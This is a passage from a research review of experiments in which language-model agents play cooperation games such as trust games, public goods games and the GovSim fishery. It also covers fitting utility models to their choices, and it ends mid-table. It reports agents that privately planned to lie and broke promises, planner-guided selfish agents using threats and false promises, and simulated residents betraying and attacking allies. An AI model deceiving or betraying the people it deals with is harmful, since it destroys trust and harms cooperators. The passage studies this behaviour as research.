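Liu and colleagues tried to separate the individual model's behavior from the pair's by giving the two players memories of different lengths. In the trust game, a copy of Gemma with a two-round memory cooperated 38 percent of the time, and its partner, with an 80-round memory, cooperated 18 percent of the time. In all five models they tested, the player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. But the two roles in the trust game have different payoffs, and player 1 always has the short memory in the reported results, so some of the gap could come from the role.

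The public goods game doesn't have this problem, because its players all face the same payoffs. In groups with one short-memory player and two long-memory players, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 38 percent of the time when it had a short memory and 5 percent when it had a long one. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma and almost zero for the two Llama models. Llama-4-Scout cooperated more in a group with two long memories (90 percent) than in one with three short memories (83 percent). Long memories made some models less cooperative towards the same partners, but not all of them.

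A long prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only two real rounds remained in the record, Gemma's cooperation rose from 9.5 to 84 percent, Llama-3.3's from 7 to 97, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3 to 36. With 40 real rounds, most of the gain disappeared. Since the length never changed, the contents of the record must have caused much of the decline in cooperation.

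The invented rounds also raised cooperation beyond the effect of removing bad memories. Gemma cooperated 51 percent of the time when it saw only two rounds, and 84 percent when it also saw 78 invented good rounds. A player should trust a partner more after learning that it has cooperated 78 times, so this increase is consistent with sensible use of evidence. In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented history that mixed full cooperation with full defection, in proportions based on the original record. With two real rounds kept in the history, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 percent of the time after the all-cooperative history and 3 percent after the mixed one.

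**Written reasoning.** In another version, the models had to choose without writing anything first. With 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and 7 percent of the time with it, the largest gap at that memory length. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7, though many of the differences were small. Gemma's contributions to the public good fell from 53 percent to zero without reasoning.

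Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91 percent with two remembered rounds to 2 percent with 80. Reasoning often made the decline worse, but it can't be the only cause. A model that cooperates 100 percent of the time without reasoning may be ignoring the record of past rounds rather than forgiving its partner.

The researchers counted words in 378,000 reasoning traces. As memory grew, words about risk and betrayal stayed roughly as common, while words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. They also compared terms about the future with terms about past patterns and self-protection. At 80 rounds, future terms made up roughly half of the total in combinations where cooperation lasted and a third where it declined.

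Word counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning sustains cooperation or merely accompanies it, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 traces from the public goods game, selected for their focus on the long term.

| Game | Original Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (training game) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
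| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The researchers selected traces based on their reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98 percent of the traces still ended in cooperation. Mistral may have learned to look ahead, or it may have learned to cooperate whatever happens, as the utilitarian model of Tennant and colleagues seems to have done. The transfer to games with different action labels rules out the simplest kind of copying. A scripted partner that always defects could help distinguish these possibilities, because a player that looks ahead to its own payoff should stop cooperating, while a player with a cooperative habit would continue.

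### When the tested model breaks its word

So far the tested model has mostly been the victim of betrayal, but in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) it can betray others. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, heard the other announcements and then chose its action. It then gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again when planning the next round.

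How often a model broke its promises depended on the game. When every agent in a group ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its promises 97 percent of the time in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill, which gave each a reason to order the expensive meal, and 15 percent of the time in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Claude ranged from 0 to 62 percent across the games, and Llama from 10 to 99. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90 percent of those broken promises matched a private plan in which the agent had already written that it would say one thing and do another. The prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, and included an instruction to maximize its outcome, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

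A broken promise can benefit the other players, so before calling it a betrayal, experimenters need to record who gained and who lost as well as whether the words matched the action. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones almost every time, which left everyone better off. Trust scores also need careful interpretation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon began to announce honestly that they would order the expensive meal, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4. Their payoffs stayed at the level of mutual defection throughout, so the scores measured how reliable the announcements were, not how kind the agents were.

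Some models changed their behavior quickly. Claude broke its word in every case in the first round of the restaurant game and in 6 percent of cases in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12 and 28 percent. GPT-5.2 broke its word in more than 90 percent of cases in each of the ten rounds. Such broken promises complicate any test of betrayal with live partners, because a model that withdraws its trust may be reacting to retaliation it provoked.

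### When withdrawing trust is sensible

Suppose the partner has just defected for the first time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. The partner may be a tit-for-tat player that defected by mistake, or it may intend to defect from now on. The model could forgive, which here means cooperating once more and then copying the partner's last move, or it could never cooperate again. With the usual payoffs, the expected totals from the next round on are as follows.

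| The partner is | Forgive | Never cooperate again |
|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat player who slipped | 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 | 3 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 12 |
| A constant defector | 0 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |

Forgiving gains 8 points if the defection was a slip and loses 1 if it wasn't, so even a selfish model should forgive if the chance of a slip is above 1/9. In the games of Liu and colleagues, which have a 0.99 chance of another round, the chance of a slip only has to be above about 1 percent. Refusing to cooperate ever again after one defection is hard to defend in a game like that, though it was reasonable for a selfish GPT-4 that knew when its game would end.

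Repeated defection by a partner weakens the case for trying cooperation again, but how much depends on what the model was doing at the time. Twenty rounds in which the model cooperated and the partner defected give much more evidence about the partner than 80 rounds in which both defected, because in those 80 rounds neither player offered anything the other could return. In one trace from the trust game, Gemma treated its partner's steady defection as a reason to keep defecting, although its own defection may have helped keep the partner defecting.

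A model can also be too slow to stop trusting agents that lie. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the restaurant game, it tended to believe their promises to order cheaply and ordered cheaply too. It averaged 0.82 points a round and they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama could see after each round who had lied. An agent trying to maximize its own outcome should have stopped believing them.

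What counts as a failure also depends on the assigned values. The next table is for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and three possible instructions. The reciprocal player weighs its partner's payoff equally with its own if the partner cooperated in the last round, and ignores it if the partner defected.

| Assigned value | Partner defects once, then cooperates | Partner always defects | Known last round, after the partner has returned to cooperation |
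|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Return to cooperation, if the future is long enough | Defect | Defect |
| Largest total | Keep cooperating | Keep cooperating | Cooperate |
| Reciprocal | Return to cooperation | Defect | Cooperate |

As in the trust game, a model told to maximize the total payoff departs from its instructions if it stops cooperating after a betrayal, even though that reaction would be understandable in a person. Selfish and reciprocal players behave alike until the last round. To tell a selfish player's strategic forgiveness from a reciprocal player's forgiveness, an experimenter should wait until the partner has made amends, then announce the last round before it is played.

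## Testing groups that share a resource

In a two-player game, a player who is betrayed can stop cooperating. In a group that shares a resource, this response also harms members who cooperated. If one of five boats overfishes a lake and another retaliates by taking more, the three boats that kept to the limit lose fish too. The members have to restrain one another by other means, mostly by talking, and the result depends on who else is in the group as well as on what each member values.

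*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects in a five-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. When all five players ran on the same model and couldn't communicate, they contributed something 59 percent of the time, averaged over six models. Public messages raised this to 92 percent. Private messages alone raised it to 70 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with them than with no messages.

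How much a model contributed also depended on which other models were in its group. Copies of Qwen Plus never contributed when they could not communicate, and contributed 62 percent of the time when they could talk freely. When one Qwen agent played with four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent for 20 rounds, even though agents could not punish free-riders. But in groups that contained both Qwen and Grok 3, the two models that contributed least on their own, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

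*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of agents harvesting a shared resource, where the agents were assigned altruistic values, selfish values or a mix of the two. The share of altruists had no consistent effect on the outcome across models, and some altruistic groups harvested so little that they starved.

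### GovSim and the sustainable harvest

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish for up to 12 months. Each month has four steps.

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The simulation reveals what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the results freely.
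4. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is gone for good.

Two other settings, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic. All the agents have equal rights, unlike in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), where one agent may seize whatever is left in the pool.

If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, the next month starts with 2(h − x) tons, so the stock stays level when x is half of h. With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 each. If one agent takes 20 instead, the next month starts with 80 tons, and the group must take only 30 tons, or 6 each, to refill the lake in one month. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 6 tons more than if everyone had taken 10 each month, and each of the others catches 4 tons less.

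Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each of three settings. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B never got past the first month. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues found that groups of newer models, either GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, lasted all 12 months every time and never overfished.

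The early failures probably had more to do with forecasting than with values. Even a selfish agent has good reason to preserve the stock if it expects to keep fishing. Models that did better on separate questions about sustainable harvests also survived longer. Without conversation, the four strongest models overused the resource by 22 percent more.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a "universalisation" prompt, based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. Average survival rose by four months. The prompt may have encouraged moral reasoning, but it also gave the agents the answer to the hardest calculation. A control that gave them the sustainable limit without mentioning what everyone else might do would help separate these two effects.

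### The 2025 reproduction and mixed groups

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments with three runs per model. The same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. With the universalisation prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models survived twelve months instead of one or two. GPT-4o survived with or without the prompt, but the prompt raised its average catch per agent from 71 tons to 116, close to the maximum of 120. Without the prompt it had been fishing far too little, which a survival score doesn't measure.

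They also replaced the fish with household trash, which the agents had to remove at a loss to themselves, but kept the underlying mathematics the same. Eight of 11 models lasted the full 12 months in every run of the trash version, compared with three in the fishery.

Their mixed groups show how badly results from identical groups can predict what happens when models meet.

| Group | Average months survived |
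|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

Five copies of GPT-4o-mini each caught 20 tons of fish in the first month and emptied the lake. Agents can't talk until after that first harvest. In mixed groups, the stronger models then persuaded GPT-4o-mini to catch less, but when several agents had overfished, the damage was often too great to repair. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo survived in every run, but only the DeepSeek-V3 group still survived when it included one GPT-4o-mini agent. Each group had only three runs, so this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

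GPT-4o-mini overfished without any instruction to be selfish. To test deliberate selfishness, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months and told the newcomer to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, although in some runs the original members persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues made the selfish agent more skilful. A planning system wrote it a month-by-month strategy, such as greed, threats or false promises, and revised the plan as the discussion developed. One such agent among four cut average survival from 12 months to 6.0 for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. The resource collapsed fastest when the agent was openly greedy and lasted longer when it lied. The agent did much less damage when its plan was not checked or revised. A report that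 a group survived one selfish agent therefore means little unless it also describes how capable that agent was.

### Values in a community of 25

In GovSim, every agent has the same default values. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the values of a whole community of agents. Its simulation, CIVA, uses the ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures. This team is different from the one that steered Llama towards altruism.

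| Value | What it gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought, creating and exploring |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms |
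| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The community starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, and three factories. Each resident uses about one unit of resources a day and begins with about eight. A factory divides its output equally among its workers. It runs at 35 percent of capacity with four workers and at 65 percent with eight. The factories' combined capacity is 25 units a day, so even perfect coordination would barely meet everyone's needs.

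Every day, the residents observe their surroundings, exchange messages and act. They can join a factory, look for information, give resources away, propose a merger of two factories or spend resources to create a new resident. They can also attack each other. An attack between equals succeeds half the time, and an attacker with two units more than its target succeeds about 88 percent of the time. A successful attack removes the target and transfers its resources to the attacker. Attackers lose nothing if they fail, so a selfish resident has plenty of reason to attack.

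To strengthen or remove a value, the researchers added a short statement to the prompt. The main measure is the average size of the population relative to its starting size:

nAUP = (1/T) × the sum of N(t)/N(0) over all T days,

where N(t) is the number of residents alive on day t. A community that keeps all 25 residents for 50 days scores 1. One that keeps them for 25 days and then loses everyone scores 0.5, as does one that drops to half its size on the first day and stays there. Researchers therefore need the population curve as well as the score.

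When the statement applied to every resident, removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasizing power or stimulation kept it small, and conformity made almost no difference. Emphasizing tradition made residents more cooperative and more equal but slower to accept newcomers, so the community grew less. Removing power didn't produce a healthy community either, because residents enforced equality so firmly that they had little incentive to expand.

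### How many residents it takes

Zhang and colleagues then gave the statements about benevolence, tradition and power to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of residents. The main text of *Human Values Matter* reports that the population score changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents lacked benevolence. The appendix places the sharp changes closer to half, and says that each level was tested with 15 residents and three runs. The evidence supports a harmful effect when a minority or near-majority of residents lack benevolence, but it doesn't establish a threshold of 25 percent.

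Another analysis estimated how much loss a community could survive. Communities started with 3 to 33 residents, and the estimate was the gap between a stable population size and a lower size below which the community tended to keep shrinking. Without any value statement, the gap was 19.0 residents. When half the residents lacked benevolence, it was 5.4, so a few deaths could start a collapse. When half rejected tradition, it widened slightly to 21.4.

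The researchers used GPT-5 to find seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including betrayal, deception and power-seeking. GPT-5 found more betrayal and deception when more residents had the power statement (a correlation of 0.87 for each). In one log, a resident with the power statement invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the one it had invited. Without benevolence, a resident sent gifts to an ally and later attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business." However, benevolence was also correlated with more sycophancy (0.79).

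### What limits the CIVA findings

The statement used to "remove" benevolence was itself an instruction to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on one's own advantage, which is close to the selfish instructions in two-player tests. Likewise, residents given the power statement sought dominance because they had been told to value it. Less obvious effects, such as tradition slowing growth, are better evidence that the agents worked out what a value implied.

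The statements also differed in strength. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's benevolence was already 5.48 by default. Strengthening it raised the score to only 5.93, while removing it lowered the score to 1.21. The experiment could therefore reveal much more about the effects of removing benevolence than of increasing it.

All 25 residents were copies of GPT-4o, so they shared any quirks of that model. A repeat with a Mistral model and a test of benevolence with 100 residents produced similar patterns, but each of those communities also used only one model. These results don't show how residents built on different models would treat one another.

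Mistakes by the AI judge, GPT-5, would affect only the findings about behaviour, because the population scores count survivors. Zhang and colleagues checked its labels for 30 three-day extracts by hand and found no errors. That is encouraging, but a judge that got one extract in ten wrong would still pass such a check about 4 percent of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-5 may share biases with the models it was judging, and they treat its labels as descriptions of interactions rather than proof of intent.

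### Hundreds of agents

Running hundreds of live agents is expensive because each one has to read the record and respond in every round. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies in words, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then turned each one into a program. The 9,216 programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256. They received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't communicate.

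Welfare generally fell as the share of selfish programs rose, but the point at which it fell varied. In the public goods game, groups of Claude or GPT programs did much worse once the share of collective programs dropped to about 40 percent. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated more, which kept welfare fairly high. In the common-pool resource game, groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mixture, but groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when every program was collective.

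Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with better results. The table shows where the population settled, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
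|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players, who then earn more than players in other groups, so others imitate them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective players by chance.

The payoffs also changed with group size. The public goods multiplier was always 2, so a contributor got back half of each unit contributed in a group of four and about 3 percent in a group of 64. If the altruism weight w applies to the others' total payoff, contributing is the correct choice when w is above 1/4 in the group of four and above about 0.33 in the group of 64. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would need an adjustment such as raising the larger group's multiplier to about 2.9, which would bring its threshold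 back to 1/4.

### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents change the rules of the GovSim fishery. The agents wrote laws as short programs, previewed each law's effects and voted on it. Laws that won a majority took effect and stayed in force. A law could limit catches, move resources between agents or expel an agent.

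The five agents each needed 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 in total. In the abundant version, the lake could supply 50. In the harshest version, its capacity shrank until it could supply only 28, enough for four agents. Eight models played each version five times with the power to make laws and five times without it. With abundance, lawmaking raised the share of communities that reached the end with nobody starving from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 percent.

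The agents often proposed the expulsion that could have saved the rest, then voted it down. Across all versions, laws whose preview named a victim passed 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for catch limits. In the harshest version, extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5 percent. But this measure also counted communities that had expelled members as successes. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents.

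Rehm then kept the state of the game and one law, which would remove a player, fixed and varied what the voters saw. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the player, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come in a later round. When the removal was immediate but the preview didn't name the player, the law passed 15 percent of the time, so the delay mattered more than the name. Most voters knew what they were approving, since two thirds of their written reasons for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal.

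A second frozen vote tested self-sacrifice. Under the harshest conditions, agents voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time. A short note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The notes made little difference when fish were abundant and removing someone would save nobody. This is good evidence that the agents' choices depended on the values they were given, because the same note led to different votes when the consequences changed.

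Across all conditions, however, the note about duty raised support for the voter's own removal by about 36 percentage points and for a peer's by only 6. This difference doesn't fit a simple concern for the largest total, since an agent with that value should treat both removals alike. The models seem to have understood duty as a call to sacrifice themselves.

### Designing a group test

Groups of identical models are the best starting point for testing a value, because the experimenter can change only one sentence in every prompt. Mixed groups better resemble a world where agents from different companies meet, but they need a baseline for each model from a group made up only of that model. The experimenter should also assign every value to every model in turn. If Claude is always assigned altruism and Qwen is always assigned egoism, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the model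 from the effect of the value.

The experimenter should fix the number of selfish agents in advance and raise it one agent at a time, from none to all. CIVA assigned values by probability instead. In a community of 15 where each resident has a 25 percent chance of lacking benevolence, the number who lack it would usually vary between two and five, which makes a threshold harder to locate.

Agents in the same run influence one another, so a run with 25 residents over 50 days provides only one independent result about a community. Three runs per condition are common, as in the reproduction of GovSim and in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, which spread 108 games over 36 conditions. But a community with a true survival rate of 50 percent has a one in eight chance of surviving all three. An experimenter needs about 40 runs of each condition to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a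 survival rate of 50 percent from one of 80 percent. Five runs can also be too few. Seyedin and colleagues tested silent groups of Gemini agents in two experiments with apparently the same settings, and the agents contributed 96 percent of the time in one and 55.5 percent in the other.

Researchers should report individual measures alongside group ones. Seyedin's team counted any positive contribution as cooperation, so Claude scored 100 percent when it gave half its tokens without communication, and still scored 100 percent when public messages led it to give them all. In a commons, researchers should record each agent's harvest, what it promised and what it expected the others to take. The first harvest in GovSim is useful because it comes before any discussion and reflects only the agent's own values and forecast.

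Later choices are harder to interpret because each agent has a different history by then. Two-player tests can solve this problem by using invented histories, and a method based on Rehm's frozen votes could do the same for groups. The experimenter can save one month's record from a group run, show it to copies of a model with different assigned values, and compare their next harvests.

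## Estimating values from choices

If copies of a model with different assigned values start from the same saved record and harvest different amounts, the instructions probably had some effect. But the size of a harvest doesn't show how much weight a copy gives to other players' payoffs, because the same action can have several causes. A model that contributes to a public good in 70 percent of its games may care about the other players, expect them to reciprocate later, or choose inconsistently. Poor planning can also make a generous player look selfish. In the earlier lake example, a player who values everyone's catch equally but looks only one season ahead takes all 50 remaining fish, as a selfish player might.

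Expected repayment and poor planning can't explain a language model's choice in a single-round game or a known last round. But a language model can choose inconsistently in any game, and separating that inconsistency from its values requires a statistical model.

### A utility function that allows for noise

The utility function gives each action a value, and a choice rule turns those values into probabilities. For two options, the logistic choice rule is

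P(contribute) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔU)),

where ΔU is the utility of contributing minus the utility of keeping the money. The precision β describes how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the player picks each option half the time, and as β rises it picks the better one more reliably.

In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, if the altruism weight w applies to the others' total payoff, contributing 10 tokens changes utility by 10(1.8w − 0.6). This is 3 for a player with w = 0.5 and 1.2 for one with w = 0.4, so the first player has more reason to contribute. But if the second is more precise, both can contribute 70 percent of the time, and more runs of the same game would not distinguish them. Adding a game with a multiplier of 1.2 can distinguish them, because the change in utility is then 10(1.6w − 0.7), which is positive for the first player and negative for the second.

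| | w = 0.5, β ≈ 0.28 | w = 0.4, β ≈ 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in utility, multiplier 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Contribution rate, multiplier 1.6 | 70% | 70% |
| Change in utility, multiplier 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Contribution rate, multiplier 1.2 | 57% | 40% |

The calculation also works in reverse. The log-odds of contributing, ln[P(contribute)/P(keep)], equal βΔU. Suppose a model contributes 70 percent of the time in the first game and 57 percent in the second. Its log-odds are 0.85 and 0.28, a ratio of about 3. Setting 1.8w − 0.6 equal to 3(1.6w − 0.7) gives w = 0.5, and either game then gives β. With 100 runs, chance typically moves a rate by about 5 percentage points, so the 17-point gap in the table should usually be visible.

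A completely selfish player can still cooperate at a substantial rate. With w = 0 and β ≈ 0.14, a player contributes 30 percent of the time at a multiplier of 1.6, purely because its choices are noisy.

### Altruism and noise in people

*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) used this approach with 32 American undergraduates. Each student divided 25 tokens between keeping and contributing in ten versions of a public goods game, without learning what anyone else did. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. If contributed, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each of the other group members. The researchers could therefore vary the cost of contributing and the benefit to others separately.

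Contributions rose when helping became cheaper and, in general, when it did more good. The best single estimate of altruism was 0.10, meaning a person would give up at most 10 cents to give others a dollar. That corresponds to a w of about 0.09. If choices had no noise, someone with that value should contribute nothing in seven of the ten versions, but the students' average contributions in those seven ranged from 4.9 to 12.4 tokens. Reading those contributions directly as altruism would have greatly exaggerated how much the students cared about one another.

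The average also concealed large differences between individual estimates, which ran from about −0.5 to 0.5. Pooling several wordings of a prompt can hide similar differences in a language model's choices. A 70 percent contribution rate might mean that the model contributes in 70 percent of runs under every wording, or that it always contributes under seven of ten wordings and never under the other three. Only the first pattern fits a single w with some noise.

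Goeree and colleagues also found that people cared about more than the others' total. They contributed an average of 7.7 tokens when each token gave 6 cents to one person, and 4.9 when it gave 2 cents to each of three people. A model that puts weight w on the total predicts the same contribution in both cases.

### How to read β

The size of a fitted β depends on the units of the payoffs, so it does not measure how rational a model is on its own. If payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, β is 100 times smaller for the same behaviour.

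Fitted precision, β, also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that β mixes this setting with the model's preferences. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a 70 percent contribution rate becomes 84 percent and β doubles, though w stays the same. When the model reasons in writing first, the effect is harder to predict because the temperature affects every word of the reasoning.

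The logistic rule suits language models in one respect, because a model that picks between labelled options computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this process has exactly the form of a standard economic model of random choice. However, the scores don't have to rise in proportion to the payoffs, so the experimenter has to test whether they do by changing the payoffs.

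A little noise in a model's choices makes w easier to measure. If a model always contributes at a multiplier of 1.6 and never at 1.2, we can tell only that w is between 0.33 and 0.44, the range worked out earlier.

### Adding planning, habit and lapses

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues extended this approach to several motives and several kinds of imperfect decision. Their Preference-Behavior Model uses the utility function

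U = M × [(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff] − Q × (gap between payoffs) + V × (environmental outcome).

M is the weight on money, Q the weight on equality and V the weight on the environment. Q is negative for a player who likes inequality. The researchers required M, |Q| and V to add up to 1 because otherwise doubling all three weights and halving β would predict the same choices.

The players choose a whole number from 0 to 10, so the logistic rule has to cover 11 actions. Each action's probability is proportional to e raised to β times its value. The full model then adds terms for other ways in which choices can depart from the best one:

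- **Short planning.** With probability ω, the model considers only the current round. Otherwise it plans to the end of the game, though a separate discount factor can give later rounds less weight.
- **Repetition.** A number b is added to the exponent for whatever action the model took in the previous round. If b = 1, the odds of repeating that action rather than any given alternative are about 2.7 times higher.
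- **Lapses.** With probability ε, the model picks any of the 11 actions at random.

Together these give

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action if planning to the end) + ω × P(action if considering only this round)] + ε/11.

The lapse term stops a few absurd choices from distorting the rest of the fit. Without it, the only way to account for a rare, serious mistake would be to lower β, which would make all the model's other choices look noisy too.

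To fit the model, a computer tries many combinations of weights and behavioural terms and favours those that give high probabilities to the observed choices. If the language model contributed four tokens and a combination gave that choice a probability of 0.3, the decision multiplies the combination's score by 0.3. The fit starts from the assumption that the language model usually plans ahead and chooses well, and moves away from it when other assumptions explain the choices better. It produces a range for each parameter because different combinations can explain the same choice. For example, a low contribution could come from a low w, short planning or discounting.

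### The experiment

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool resource game. Each model played with one scripted partner whose rule it knew. Each game had 500 scenarios. The researchers ran 100 of them ten times each, to see how consistent the choices were, and the other 400 once. They repeated this for each model with 24 value profiles and a control without assigned values, about 315,000 games in total.

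The profiles combined concern for money, equality or inequality, and the environment, with w set to 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompts described these priorities in words, without giving numbers or mentioning moves. One profile included no concern for any of the outcomes, so the estimates could be compared with targets for only the other 23.

The same models answered 15 elicitation instruments containing 220 menus of options. Ten were established tests, including the SVO slider, and five were new. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens and an environmental benefit, such as the retirement of European emission permits. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers. They included only β and lapses as behavioural terms because isolated choices require no planning.

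### Elicited and revealed preferences

When the models had no assigned values, elicitation and the games gave very different results. In elicitation, all three models valued the recipient's payoff about as much as their own (w near 0.5). In the games, w was close to zero. The environmental weight was high in elicitation and lower in every game, falling almost to zero in the commons. Concern about inequality was negligible in both settings.

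These estimates can imply opposite moves. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, with no environmental effect. A player with w = 0.5 should contribute all 10 tokens, and one with w = 0 should contribute none. To check whether the difference showed up in play, Abels and colleagues used the elicitation results to predict choices in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than its elicited preferences predicted. A short planning horizon can't explain the gap, because no later rounds remained to plan for.

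It remains unclear what explains the difference between the results of the games and the elicitation tasks. Several goals conflicted in the games, while most of the elicitation tasks isolated one or two. The elicitation tasks also involved a passive recipient, whereas the partner in the games followed an announced rule, and models may be more generous to a passive recipient. An experimenter could investigate by presenting the same one-round payoffs both as an allocation question and as a game.

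A model can be very consistent across questions of one kind without acting on the same preferences elsewhere, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that its questionnaire answers are random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between utility and behaviour in seven other models, but first shows that their elicited preferences were orderly. Researchers fitted a ranking to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. The rankings were 94.4 percent accurate on average at predicting choices the researchers had held back.

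A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. In moral dilemmas, *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let models answer that both actions were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. It left these answers out of the preference rankings and reported their frequency separately. An option to answer "equal" would also suit a trust game receiver with w = 0.5, who is indifferent to how much it returns.

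### How closely choices followed assigned values

The estimates broadly matched the values that Abels and colleagues assigned. The correlation between the target weights and the estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the commons and 0.83 in elicitation. The table shows some of the underlying averages.

| Assigned weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
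|---|---|---|---|
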